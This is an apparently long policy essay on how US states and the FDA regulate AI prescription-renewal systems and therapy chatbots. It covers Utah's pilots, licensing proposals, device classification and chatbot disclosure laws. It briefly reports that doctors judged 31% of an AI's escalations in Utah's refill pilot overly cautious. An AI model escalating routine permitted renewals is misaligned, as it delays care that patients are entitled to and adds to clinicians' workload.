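Supervision loosens in three phases. Doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it does. From then on, they check 5–10% of renewals each month.

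Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the results the state published from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor approved most of the rest, so at least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The AI escalated the other 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of those escalations overly cautious.

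These numbers are encouraging but weak evidence of safety. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the sample was small. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in the phase designed for its first 250 patients. The state has since begun an independent review.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had begun. In April it called for an immediate suspension, arguing that every refill requires a clinical reassessment. The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that medical professionals had vetted the plan and a doctor was still approving every renewal. The American College of Physicians (2026) later urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. The FDA has signalled that it does not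 plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Bressman supports licensing AI but thinks Utah is doing it badly. He objects that companies define their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them, and deploy their systems with a promise to study performance later. He compares this to American medicine before the Flexner Report of 1910, which exposed how uneven medical schools were and led to common standards. Utah's defenders could answer that somebody has to collect the data needed to set common standards. This argument is reasonable for the first phase, in which a doctor checks everything, but less persuasive for the third phase.

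Utah has a second agreement, closer to therapy, that lets a company called Legion use AI to renew prescriptions for maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety. The Utah Department of Commerce requires the AI to agree with doctors in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The AI must hand the patient over to a human if it detects suicidality, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

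### Examining a therapy chatbot

A licensing exam for a therapy chatbot would need to test its conduct over long conversations more than its knowledge. Examiners would check, for example, whether it detects suicidal intent that a client only hints at, and whether it still challenges a delusion after 40 friendly messages. Because the same model can answer the same message differently, they would have to run each case many times and look at the worst results as well as the average.

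The simulated clients could be trained actors, scripts written by clinicians, or other language models. Actors are the most realistic and the most expensive. Language models can simulate thousands of clients overnight, but these clients may be unusually articulate and cooperative, and a client built on the same model as the chatbot might share its weaknesses. A sensible examination would probably use language models for most of the tests and actors to check that the results hold with humans.

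The test cases should include clients whom a warm, agreeable chatbot is likely to fail. One might have obsessive-compulsive disorder and ask for the same reassurance every evening, which tends to feed the compulsion. Another might be a 15-year-old who claims to be 19. A third might show signs of mania, such as feeling wonderful while sleeping three hours a night, and want help drafting a resignation letter. Examiners would have to keep some cases secret so that developers couldn't train on them.

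The supervised period is harder to copy from medicine. In Utah, a doctor can hold a prescription for a few hours before it goes to the pharmacy. A therapist cannot hold every message for approval without ruining the conversation, so the supervisor must either watch live or read the transcript after any harm has occurred. Illinois and Nevada would also have to amend their bans before such a residency could take place there.

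A first license might reasonably cover only structured exercises for adults with mild or moderate anxiety or depression whom a clinician has already assessed. The chatbot would not diagnose anyone, and Legion's rules on suicidality and mania would be a good starting point for deciding when it must hand a patient over to a person.

People download these apps without a hospital in between, so local credentialing would mostly disappear and the central licence would have to provide nearly all the protection. Local credentialing may not be much of a safeguard in medicine either. OR Manager (2025) reports that smaller hospitals may lack the resources to test AI tools and end up trusting vendors' assurances.

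### How many supervised cases are enough?

A chatbot that completes 3,000 supervised cases without a serious failure could still fail seriously in nearly 1 in 1,000 cases.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. So after 3,000 cases with no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases with no failures, or about 47,000 with one.

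By the same rule, zero serious failures among all 1,250 patients in Utah's first two phases would show only that such failures happen in fewer than about 1 in 400 cases.

If each case is one conversation, the review workload is manageable: 30,000 conversations at half an hour each would occupy nine full-time reviewers for about a year. But therapy can go wrong slowly, so a case should arguably be a whole course of treatment. If each course has ten conversations, reviewing 30,000 courses would occupy about 90 reviewers for a year.

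Rare types of clients are a bigger problem. If 2% of clients become suicidal during treatment, 3,000 cases include only 60 of them. Even if the chatbot handles all 60 well, its true failure rate with such clients could still be as high as 1 in 20. Examiners can simulate as many suicidal clients as they like, but the result then depends on how closely the simulations resemble real people.

No state requires anything like this of human trainees, who may see a few hundred clients before getting a licence. Proponents could fairly call this a double standard, but I think the difference in scale justifies it. A counsellor who seriously fails 1 client in 1,000 may go years without a serious failure, while a chatbot with the same failure rate and a million clients would seriously fail about 1,000 of them.

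### Who or what holds the licence

Bressman and colleagues propose giving developers a licence for the base model (Trang, 2025, *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*). ALEC's draft licenses the company that operates the service. Bergman's comments favour something closer to ALEC's approach, since he argues that clinical risk arises where a system is deployed, not in the model itself.

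One firm may supply the model for a therapy app, a second may tune it on therapy transcripts, and a third may write the instructions and sell subscriptions. A licence for the base model would reveal little about how the app treats clients, because the third firm could instruct the model to keep them talking for as long as possible. Licensing the third firm makes more sense, but that firm may have no control over the model.

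ALEC's draft requires companies to keep a record of every version of their software for two years so that investigators can replay a patient's encounter. But it exempts inaccessible outside models, and the exemption specifically mentions general-purpose language models. If a chatbot encouraged a client to stop eating, investigators might recover the app's instructions but not the model that wrote the reply.

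The most workable answer is probably to license the exact combination that passed the tests, make the operator responsible for it, and require the model's supplier to keep that version available. This would cost more, and clients would sometimes get an older model than the one they could use for free elsewhere.

### Updates, suspensions and identical copies

A software update can change a chatbot's manner overnight, much faster than a human therapist's habits change, so annual retesting would miss most of these changes. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes commentary on the pilot by Michelle Mello of Stanford, who warns of "scope creep", in which vendors significantly change a tool after its adoption without facing the original level of scrutiny. But repeating the whole residency after every update would also delay safety fixes.

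Proponents can reasonably reply that software is much easier to re-examine than a person. A regulator could repeat the simulated-client tests after each update and require new supervised cases only if the results changed.

Suspension is harder to apply to an AI system. When a board suspends a psychologist, a few dozen clients need someone new. If it suspended a chatbot with two million users, many of them would lose their only support on the same day, and there would be far too few therapists to take them. Knowing this, a board might hesitate to act even when it should. ALEC's draft requires a wind-down plan, but its detailed provisions cover transferring data within 72 hours and maintaining insurance, not who will support the clients. Milder sanctions, such as blocking new users or restoring an earlier version, would probably be more useful than suspension in most cases.

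Identical copies of a chatbot also share the same failures. If one therapist doesn't recognise a teenager's slang for self-harm, another might, but a chatbot that misses it will tend to miss it with every teenager. The benefit is that a single fix reaches everyone, and every supervised case adds to the evidence about the same system, which is not true of human trainees.

In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published alongside the original proposal, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the proposal a "clever thought experiment" and welcome its flexibility. They doubt that it could replace central regulation, because someone must assess a model's potential for harm before release. They also consider liability unresolved and question whether licensing bodies could develop the necessary expertise. Proponents' plans partly answer the first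 two doubts by including a federal body and rules for shifting liability. The doubt about expertise is harder to answer until some board has tried, although the FDA has also raised competency-based assessment in a discussion paper.

The editorial adds that existing frameworks can adequately regulate many single-purpose AI applications. These might include a chatbot built only to treat depression, even if it runs on a general language model. If so, the case for a new kind of licence is strongest for general-purpose assistants, which ALEC's draft would often exempt.

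## The case for treating therapy software as a medical device

A company must show the FDA that a pacemaker is safe and effective before selling it. Supporters of device regulation would apply the same rule to software that treats depression. They care more about whether the people who use a chatbot get better than about whether it could pass a therapist's exam.

This approach has practical advantages over licensing. One federal decision covers all 50 states, and the FDA already employs people who review clinical trials, inspect companies and oversee recalls. A good trial also directly measures how clients do, whereas a licence certifies years of training, which is indirect evidence of the same thing.

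One objection to this view is that human psychotherapy never has to pass such a test. The FDA regulates products and leaves professional practice to the states, so a psychologist can try a new technique the day after reading about it. A software company could fairly ask why it should have to prove more than its human competitors. One possible answer is the difference in scale, which might also justify stricter licensing tests for chatbots. Another is that a company can keep a version of its software unchanged long enough to test it, which nobody can do with a therapist.

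### How US law decides what counts as a device

Under federal law, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease, or to affect the body's structure or function without working as a drug does. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) explains that "intent" here means the objective intent of whoever is responsible for the product's labelling. Advertising is the obvious evidence of intent, but the FDA can also look at the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. A disclaimer therefore helps a company, but it doesn't by itself determine whether the product is a device.

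Congress has excluded some software from the definition of a medical device, including software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to any disease. The FDA cannot bring such products back under its authority by rewriting its guidance. Some other software meets the definition, but the FDA considers it low-risk and chooses not to enforce the rules, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. The FDA's examples include an app that offers a "skill of the day" to people with a diagnosed psychiatric condition when their anxiety rises, and one that sends reminders and motivational messages to people recovering from addiction.

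In January 2026 the FDA updated two guidance documents that describe the limits of its authority. The general wellness guidance covers low-risk products that promote general health, such as those for stress management, and products that use healthy habits to help people live well with a chronic condition. The changes mostly concerned wearable sensors, such as those that estimate blood pressure. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had loosened some limits on wellness tools but had not changed how it regulates AI software that counts as a device.

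The second document covers clinical decision support, software that helps professionals make decisions about patients. As Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains, the FDA asks whether the software supports the professional's judgement instead of replacing it, and whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The exclusion covers only software for professionals, so a tool that suggests diagnoses to a psychologist and gives its reasons might qualify, but a chatbot that talks to patients cannot.

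The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices, the least risky, rarely need review before sale. For most class II devices, the company files a "510(k)" notification showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If nothing comparable exists, the company can instead make a De Novo request, which, if granted, creates a new category of device, usually with its own requirements for testing and labelling. Class III devices need premarket approval, for which the company must show that the device is safe and effective without relying on an earlier product.

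### Three claims for one chatbot

Suppose a company builds a chatbot on a large language model. The chatbot talks with users about their problems and teaches exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. What the FDA can require depends heavily on how the company describes the chatbot.

A chatbot marketed with the slogan "helps you manage stress" is probably not a medical device, because stress is not a disease and the exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software seems to apply. The company could still lose that exclusion through the product's design. If the chatbot gives users a depression questionnaire, tells them they have moderate depression and starts an eight-week programme, the FDA would have a good argument that the company intends it to diagnose and treat depression.

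"Coaching for people living with depression" is the hardest of the three to classify. It names a disease, so the lifestyle exclusion probably doesn't apply, and its classification depends on what the coaching involves. Encouraging regular sleep and exercise fits the wellness guidance fairly well. Offering one coping exercise a day resembles the FDA's own example of enforcement discretion. But a chatbot that spends 40 minutes helping someone challenge the belief that life is hopeless is doing what a therapist would do for depression, and could do serious harm if it went wrong. The FDA could reasonably treat that chatbot as a device it should review, though no published rule defines exactly where coaching ends.

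A chatbot whose maker claims that it "treats major depressive disorder" is a medical device and needs FDA authorisation. The FDA has a class II category for computerised behavioural therapy, but it covers software used alongside ordinary care under a clinician's supervision. A chatbot that works alone and writes its own replies would have trouble showing that it is equivalent to such software, so it would probably need a De Novo request or premarket approval.

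The company would also need a clinical trial. Because many people in behavioural health studies improve on a placebo, the FDA says trials typically compare the device with a sham or an active alternative that matches it in everything except the therapeutic element. Such a control is hard to design for a chatbot. A sham that chats pleasantly about films might itself make a lonely person feel better, and if warmth is part of how therapy works, the sham contains some of the treatment. A cold, useless sham would make the chatbot look effective, but participants would soon guess which one they had.

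### What the FDA's advisers wanted

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee how it should handle generative AI devices for mental health. The transcript, FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), lists 11 members, including three psychiatrists and a psychologist, with cardiologist Ami Bhatt as chair. Bhatt said at the start that the meeting was not about broadly available AI platforms, so it did not cover the systems most people use for support.

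The FDA presented its Digital Health Advisory Committee with a hypothetical patient with major depressive disorder who is often tearful, has repeatedly refused therapy and is willing to try software. In the scenario, a clinician prescribes a chatbot that imitates a conversation with a therapist, for the patient to use alone at home. The FDA then varied the product. The table draws on two FDA documents, the minutes, titled *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), and the shorter *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025).

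| Product | Committee's view | What members wanted to see |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription chatbot for adults with diagnosed depression | Could widen access, with substantial risks | A full clinical evaluation first, a plan for worsening symptoms, and trials with better comparisons than a waitlist |
| The same chatbot without a prescription | Worth considering only for mild depression | Results as good as supervised use, a way to confirm the diagnosis, and long-term safety data |
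| A non-prescription chatbot that also diagnoses depression | Substantially riskier | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, ways to rule out other illnesses, and extensive randomised trials |
| A non-prescription chatbot that diagnoses and treats several conditions related to sadness | The highest risk | A very high standard of evidence, with several layers of assessment |
| A prescription chatbot for people aged 21 or under | Much riskier than for adults | Large paediatric trials, designs for each age group, and continuous clinical oversight |

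Members disliked waitlist controls, in which the comparison group gets nothing until the study ends. They also wanted trials to look beyond the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression score, to how well people function in daily life. Another suggestion was to measure how often the chatbot misses a safety problem. This last measure may be the most valuable, because a trial could easily report a good average score while a few participants became dangerously worse.

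The clinical evaluation before a prescription would check for causes such as substance use or a metabolic illness. Members also discussed a single-tap button that connects the user to further help. They said chatbots without a clinician may need to perform as well in trials as a device with human involvement.

The committee agreed that labels should tell users they are not talking to a human therapist. It also wanted labels to cover the product's purpose and limits, crisis information, data use and the risk of overuse. But Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the committee that people often ignore frequent alerts, and committee member Thomas Maddox argued that reminders alone cannot stop people from trusting a machine too much. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, thought that patients who avoid therapy, like the one in the FDA's hypothetical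 case, were unlikely to heed warnings.

Members wanted companies to monitor devices after sale for declining performance, excessive use and gradual drift from the authorised purpose. The prescriber should also be able to see how the patient uses the device. This is close to how a supervisor oversees a trainee, although a busy family doctor with 30 such patients might not read much of the usage data.

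### The discussion paper of August 2026

At the same meeting Patricia Areán, a former official of the National Institute of Mental Health, suggested that the FDA look to how health systems credential clinicians. Nine months later, on 18 August 2026, the agency explored a similar idea in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The agency says the paper is not guidance, changes no policy and does not address whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

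The paper first offers a way to assess risk along two axes. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes four levels on the first axis, which measures what the software does:

1. It gives information without directing the user.
2. It directs the user towards an action.
3. It acts under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts autonomously.

The second axis measures how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. A chatbot that explains what a panic attack is would score low on both axes. One that tells a user whether to go to hospital tonight directs an action, and an error could be fatal.

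Therapy chatbots are hard to classify by risk because their behavior can change during a conversation. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA's discussion paper notes that a system may become more directive over many turns. A user might begin by asking about the side effects of an antidepressant and end up with a chatbot's plan for stopping the drug. It seems sensible to rate a chatbot by the riskiest thing it can be led to do, but then almost any general language model would rate as high-risk. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA's paper does not settle which functions are devices or connect its risk levels to the three existing device classes.

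The FDA is considering a two-stage "competency-based" assessment for reviewing devices before sale. The first stage, benchmarking, would use standard tests of clinical knowledge, reasoning, communication and safety behaviour. The second, clinical confirmation, would check that the device works with patients. This resembles the proposals to license AI systems, but it would lead to permission to sell a product rather than a licence that a board could revoke.

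Some options for clinical confirmation suit therapy badly. In shadow deployment, the device runs alongside real care without affecting it. This works for software that reads X-rays, because the X-ray is the same whatever the software concludes. In therapy, what the client says next depends on the last reply, so a silent chatbot would be responding to a client who was answering someone else. Testing on old transcripts has the same problem. That leaves simulated patients, clinicians' ratings of conversations the chatbot actually conducted, and prospective studies. The FDA says prospective studies may not always be necessary, but it is hard to see how a company could show that its chatbot treats depression without one.

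The agency also has to choose a standard for comparison. It suggests that the standard for many devices could be a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). The median is the easier standard to meet, and someone who already sees a good therapist might find it too low. For someone who would otherwise get no treatment, a chatbot somewhat worse than the median therapist could still be worth having if it was safe.

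### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

The paper's most consequential idea is that the FDA might authorise a device with more uncertainty about its benefits and risks if the company monitors it closely afterwards. This makes statistical sense because, by the rule of three, a trial of a few hundred people cannot rule out rare but serious harms.

Monitoring has to be well designed to find rare but dangerous failures. One method under consideration is to have clinicians review a sample of conversations. Suppose a chatbot holds a million conversations a month and handles 1 in 10,000 dangerously badly, which is 100 a month. Clinicians who read a random 1,000 conversations each month would find about one of these every ten months. They would find far more by concentrating on conversations that mention suicide, psychosis or medication, but then they would depend on software to identify the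 right ones.

Critics at the November meeting doubted that the FDA could carry this out. Zuckerman pointed to the agency's limited staff. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen thought that companies should have to address changes in a model's behaviour before authorisation, and worried that they might later use that authorisation to defend themselves against lawsuits from people they had harmed. This worry has some legal basis, because the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval blocks many state lawsuits over a device's design or labelling. The protection is weaker or less settled for devices that take the 510(k) or De Novo routes, so a tougher review could leave injured patients with fewer ways to sue.

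The FDA has said that data collected after a device goes on sale could make up for uncertainty beforehand, but Lenz, a device regulation specialist, says that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. She also thinks some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers.

Updates are a further difficulty. A company can agree with the FDA on a "predetermined change control plan", which lists changes it may make without a new application. This suits planned improvements but is less useful when a therapy app runs on another company's model and that company changes it. The paper therefore suggests a voluntary master file, in which the model's developer gives the FDA confidential information that app makers can refer to in their applications. However, a developer that sells to thousands of businesses may see little reason to provide one.

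Business groups broadly welcomed the paper. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but asked the FDA to refine them and to exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. It warned that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. ATA Action, a telehealth advocacy group, called for manufacturers to be accountable for their devices and for wider use of change control plans, according to Pennic's *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026). The group also proposed "sandboxes", or supervised trial programmes, run jointly by federal and state regulators. These could matter a good deal for therapy, since a company can satisfy the FDA and still face a state ban.

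Formal rules may take a long time. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that key guidance followed only years later. MedTech Dive reports that the agency lists guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices among the documents it is preparing this fiscal year.

### What the FDA has authorised

The FDA has not authorised any generative AI product for a mental health condition. For *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, Moen (2026) checked the agency's list of AI-enabled devices on 29 September 2026 and found no such product among its 1,614 entries. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device.

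The FDA has authorised a small group of narrower products. By November 2025 it had authorised fewer than 20 digital mental health devices, which it described as using non-AI technologies. They cover conditions including insomnia, depression, anxiety, addiction and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and most require a prescription. For example, EndeavorRx is a video game for children with ADHD, and DaylightRx teaches cognitive behavioural techniques to adults with generalised anxiety disorder. The latest, according to Moen, is Motivista, which the FDA cleared on 30 July 2026 for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation. None of these products holds an open-ended conversation.

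Clearance has not guaranteed commercial success. Pear Therapeutics had three cleared products, for addiction and insomnia, when it filed for bankruptcy in 2023 after struggling to get insurers to pay for them. Insurance coverage may be improving. Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, told the advisory committee that insurers currently favour prescription products with FDA clearance and do not yet cover chatbots that work entirely on their own. Coverage is probably the best reason for a company to seek authorisation voluntarily.

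### The TEMPO pilot

With the FDA's agreement, some Medicare patients can now receive generative AI therapy that the agency has not authorised, through a pilot called Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO). The pilot is linked to a new Medicare payment programme for chronic conditions. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* sets out the terms. The agency plans to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, one of which is depression and anxiety. It can agree not to enforce the authorisation requirement while a company collects data on how patients do.

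In return, the device must not have the potential for serious risk, and patients must use it alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment. The company may offer it for that purpose only within the Medicare programme, and the FDA expects the company to apply for full authorisation later. The company should also propose a schedule for interim reports on harms and progress, such as every six months.

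The FDA (2026) announced in July that the first participant was Dexcom, a glucose monitoring company. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* reports that three more had joined by 21 August. One was SonderMind, whose app is for adults with moderate depression or anxiety who are also having therapy or taking medication. Another was Limbic, a London company whose service, Unpacked, comes closest to an AI therapist. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*, Unpacked's voice agent gives 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy over the telephone, with clinician oversight.

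TEMPO is a sensible way to learn about a treatment that many people will probably use anyway, and its patients, unlike most chatbot users, have a clinician. But the public cannot judge the FDA's choices very well. Limbic has published seven peer-reviewed papers, including a randomised evaluation in *Nature Medicine*, but according to Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, the exact evidence the FDA reviewed is not public. The FDA may also agree not to enforce its research rules on informed consent and ethics review. This is the hardest part of the pilot to defend, because the patients are helping to test an unproven device and telling them so would take little effort.

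The FDA's promise not to enforce its own rules also doesn't change state law. Illinois bars clinicians from letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients, so a Medicare patient in Chicago may not be able to use Unpacked.

### Calling it wellness

Companies can avoid most of these requirements by marketing a chatbot as a wellness product, and many do. The FDA acknowledges that most mental health apps on the market are wellness products it has never reviewed. Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools now on sale are "dancing around" the area the agency regulates.

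Woebot's maker sought FDA authorisation for a version of the chatbot that would treat postpartum depression, and in 2021 the agency gave that product a "breakthrough" designation, which is meant to speed up review. The company closed the app on 30 June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news outlet STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. The company also wanted to use large language models, which the agency had not worked out how to regulate. Founders have an obvious reason to blame regulators when a product fails, and Woebot may have had other commercial problems. Still, Woebot, a cautious scripted chatbot, shut down while general-purpose systems that can say almost anything gained users without FDA review.

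Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, defended the wellness route at the November meeting. Its representative, the psychologist Derrick Hull, argued that a well-designed chatbot for stress and relationship problems carries little risk and that FDA policy already deals with it. Asked how users would know the difference between wellness and medical care, Hull pointed to repeated notices that Ash cannot diagnose and that users must pair it with professional care. Zuckerman replied in effect that the categories overlap, because a vulnerable person can go from a mild problem to a crisis quickly. She seems to be right about the users, since a company that markets a chatbot for stress cannot ensure that only people with mild problems will use it.

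The FDA has some power to regulate a product despite how its maker describes it, since the product's design can show its intended use. In July 2025 it sent a warning letter to WHOOP, a maker of fitness wearables, about a blood pressure tool that the company called a wellness feature. But the agency's new wellness guidance, issued six months later, was more permissive toward such features, so the FDA does not seem eager to expand its oversight. Congress would probably have to change the law before the FDA could regulate software that really is about lifestyle and not disease, or a general assistant that people happen to confide in.

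Without such a change, device regulation would work best for companies that want to say their product treats an illness and to be paid for it as a treatment. It might also help the public tell those products from the rest. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association asked the FDA for a public list of the digital mental health tools it has cleared. The list would be cheap, and the FDA could publish it without waiting for a new framework.

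The UK and the European Union also rely largely on the maker's stated purpose, so they have much the same problem with wellness claims. In the EU, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher, and an independent body must assess it before sale. Great Britain's older rules leave much therapy software in class I, where the maker can declare that the product complies, although the government plans to move more software into higher classes. Germany is worth comparing with TEMPO because it lets health apps receive public insurance money provisionally while they collect evidence of benefit, but only after they have met the EU's safety requirements for devices.

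## The case for disclosure and liability instead of a licence

App makers tend to oppose both bans and licences, as do writers at the R Street Institute and the American Enterprise Institute, two think tanks that usually prefer light regulation. They would rely instead on disclosure, some basic safety rules and liability for harm.

### The access argument

These critics point out that people already use chatbots for support and are unlikely to stop. Karin Andrea Stephan, Earkick's chief executive, said that "millions of people are using these tools and they're not going back", according to the Associated Press report in Newsday. Many have no realistic alternative because so many Americans live in areas short of therapists. Nicholas Jacobson, whose Dartmouth lab built Therabot, said in the same report that the traditional system is "really failing folks". He also wants developers to be much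 more cautious, so he objects to bans, not to regulation in general.

On this view, a ban mostly changes which chatbot people use. In *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain* (American Enterprise Institute, 2025), Rinehart noted that the chatbot Ash had begun blocking users in Illinois. Someone in Chicago who wants to talk about panic attacks cannot use Ash but can still open ChatGPT. If Ash is safer, the ban has made that person worse off. But it is far from certain that Ash is safer, and its maker is not the best judge of that.

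The R Street Institute's *Mental Health Professionals Should Oversee AI, Not Face Sanctions for Doing So* argues that bans remove supervised uses of AI while leaving unsupervised ones in place. It opens with an eating disorder chatbot that gave weight loss tips, and it doesn't claim that chatbots are safe. According to the article, Illinois clinicians have lost tools such as AI journaling assistants and structured anxiety exercises, while clients can still use commercial apps without supervision. The article also states that an unlicensed life coach could guide a client through a chatbot session. This seems overstated, because the Illinois act doesn't exempt life coaches by name, and a coach who offered therapy would break the same ban as anyone else.

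I think R Street's point about supervision is right, but it is an argument only against the rules that bind clinicians. A state could drop those rules and still forbid companies to sell therapy with no clinician involved, which is roughly what Rhode Island and Vermont have done.

Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada laws through the National Association of Social Workers, rejects the access argument. He told the Associated Press that not everyone who feels sad needs a therapist, and that offering a bot to seriously ill people because therapists are scarce is "such a privileged position". This is a fair complaint about a health system in which only the rich might end up seeing psychologists while everyone else uses software. But it is a weaker answer to someone on a six-month waiting list, because banning chatbots does not shorten the wait.

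The access argument also applies to fewer people than its supporters tend to suggest, because most people who use AI for health do not cite cost or access as a major reason. For them, the case for chatbots has to rest on convenience and adults' freedom to choose their own help.

### Utah's alternative to a ban

Rinehart recommends Utah's law as the alternative to a ban. The law took effect on 7 May 2025 and grew partly out of the state's agreement with the maker of a mental health chatbot for students. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* describes that agreement.

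Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) contains the rules for companies. It covers a generative chatbot if its conversations resemble those a person would have in confidence with a licensed therapist, and if the supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. It excludes scripted meditations and tools that only match people with human therapists.

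Utah's law could cover ChatGPT, which Nevada's ban probably misses, because of the words "a reasonable person would believe". Plenty of reasonable people believe that ChatGPT can help them manage anxiety, so Utah could argue that its law applies whatever OpenAI says the product is for.

A covered chatbot must disclose that it is AI before the user can access its features, at the start of any conversation after a seven-day gap, and whenever the user asks. Someone who talks to it every evening for a year might therefore see the notice only once.

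The company may not sell or share a user's identifiable health information, or anything the user types. It may share health information with a provider if the user consents, with the user's health plan at the user's request, and with contractors that keep the chatbot working, under federal health privacy rules. Because these exceptions mention only health information, read literally they would let an app built on another firm's model send that firm a message about panic attacks but not one about football, which lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended.

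The chatbot may advertise a product during a conversation only if it labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship. The company may not use what people type to choose which products to show them or to tailor the advertisements. But it may use their messages to decide when to advertise the chatbot itself, so it could apparently wait until a user sounded desperate to offer the paid plan.

Utah's Division of Consumer Protection can fine a company up to $2,500 per violation. A court can also order the company to give up money it made by breaking the law, and can fine it up to $5,000 for each breach of an order. The law does not give users a new right to sue.

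### The safety policy

Utah also gives companies a reason to do more than the minimum. Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), the bill that created these rules, added a defence for a company that the state accuses of unlicensed practice or unprofessional conduct. The company must prove that it filed a written safety policy with the state and was following all of it at the time. The policy has to set out the chatbot's purpose, abilities and limits, and explain how the company:

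- involves licensed therapists in development and review
- tests the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure that it poses "no greater risk" than therapy with a licensed therapist
- identifies foreseeable harms and lets users report bad conversations
- responds in real time when someone is in acute physical danger
- arranges regular, objective reviews, which can be internal
- puts users' mental health ahead of engagement and profit

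The company must also keep records of the underlying models, the training data and its handling of users' data.

These requirements are close to licence conditions, but the act doesn't require an official to approve the policy, so the first person to read it critically may be a lawyer preparing a case. The "no greater risk" test is demanding on paper, but a company could hardly prove it had passed without knowing how often human therapy does serious harm and running a very large number of test conversations. In practice, the state would probably have to settle for evidence that the company had tested sensibly.

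The defence is also narrower than some summaries imply, because it does not protect a company from the $2,500 fines or from a negligence suit by an injured user. This fits the theory behind the approach, in which a company does not need a licence but is still liable for what goes wrong.

### Companion-chatbot laws

A second group of laws covers companion chatbots, and several could also apply to therapy apps and general assistants. New York acted first, with *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). The bill covers systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A therapy chatbot that begins with "How has your sleep been since Tuesday?" might well qualify.

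California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), applies to chatbots based on what they can do. It covers those that give human-like responses, are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over time. StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots* reports that Governor Newsom signed it the same week he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which he feared might amount to a total ban on minors' use of chatbots. He later vetoed SB 903, the therapy bill, so he has twice rejected a broad restriction after accepting rules on disclosure and safety.

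*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts 11 states that had chatbot laws of this general kind by June 2026. The table compares New York's and California's 2025 laws with two later ones. It draws on *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) and, for remedies in Oregon and Washington, on Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) and Mondaq.

| Law | In force | When the company must disclose that it is AI | Reporting | Who may sue, and for what |
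|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | At the start, at most once a day, and every three hours | None | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | When a reasonable person would be misled; every three hours for known minors | Yearly to the state's suicide prevention office from July 2027 | Injured users, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees |
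| Oregon SB 1546 | January 2027 | When a reasonable person would think it human; every three hours for minors | Yearly, on a public website | Injured users, $1,000 per violation |
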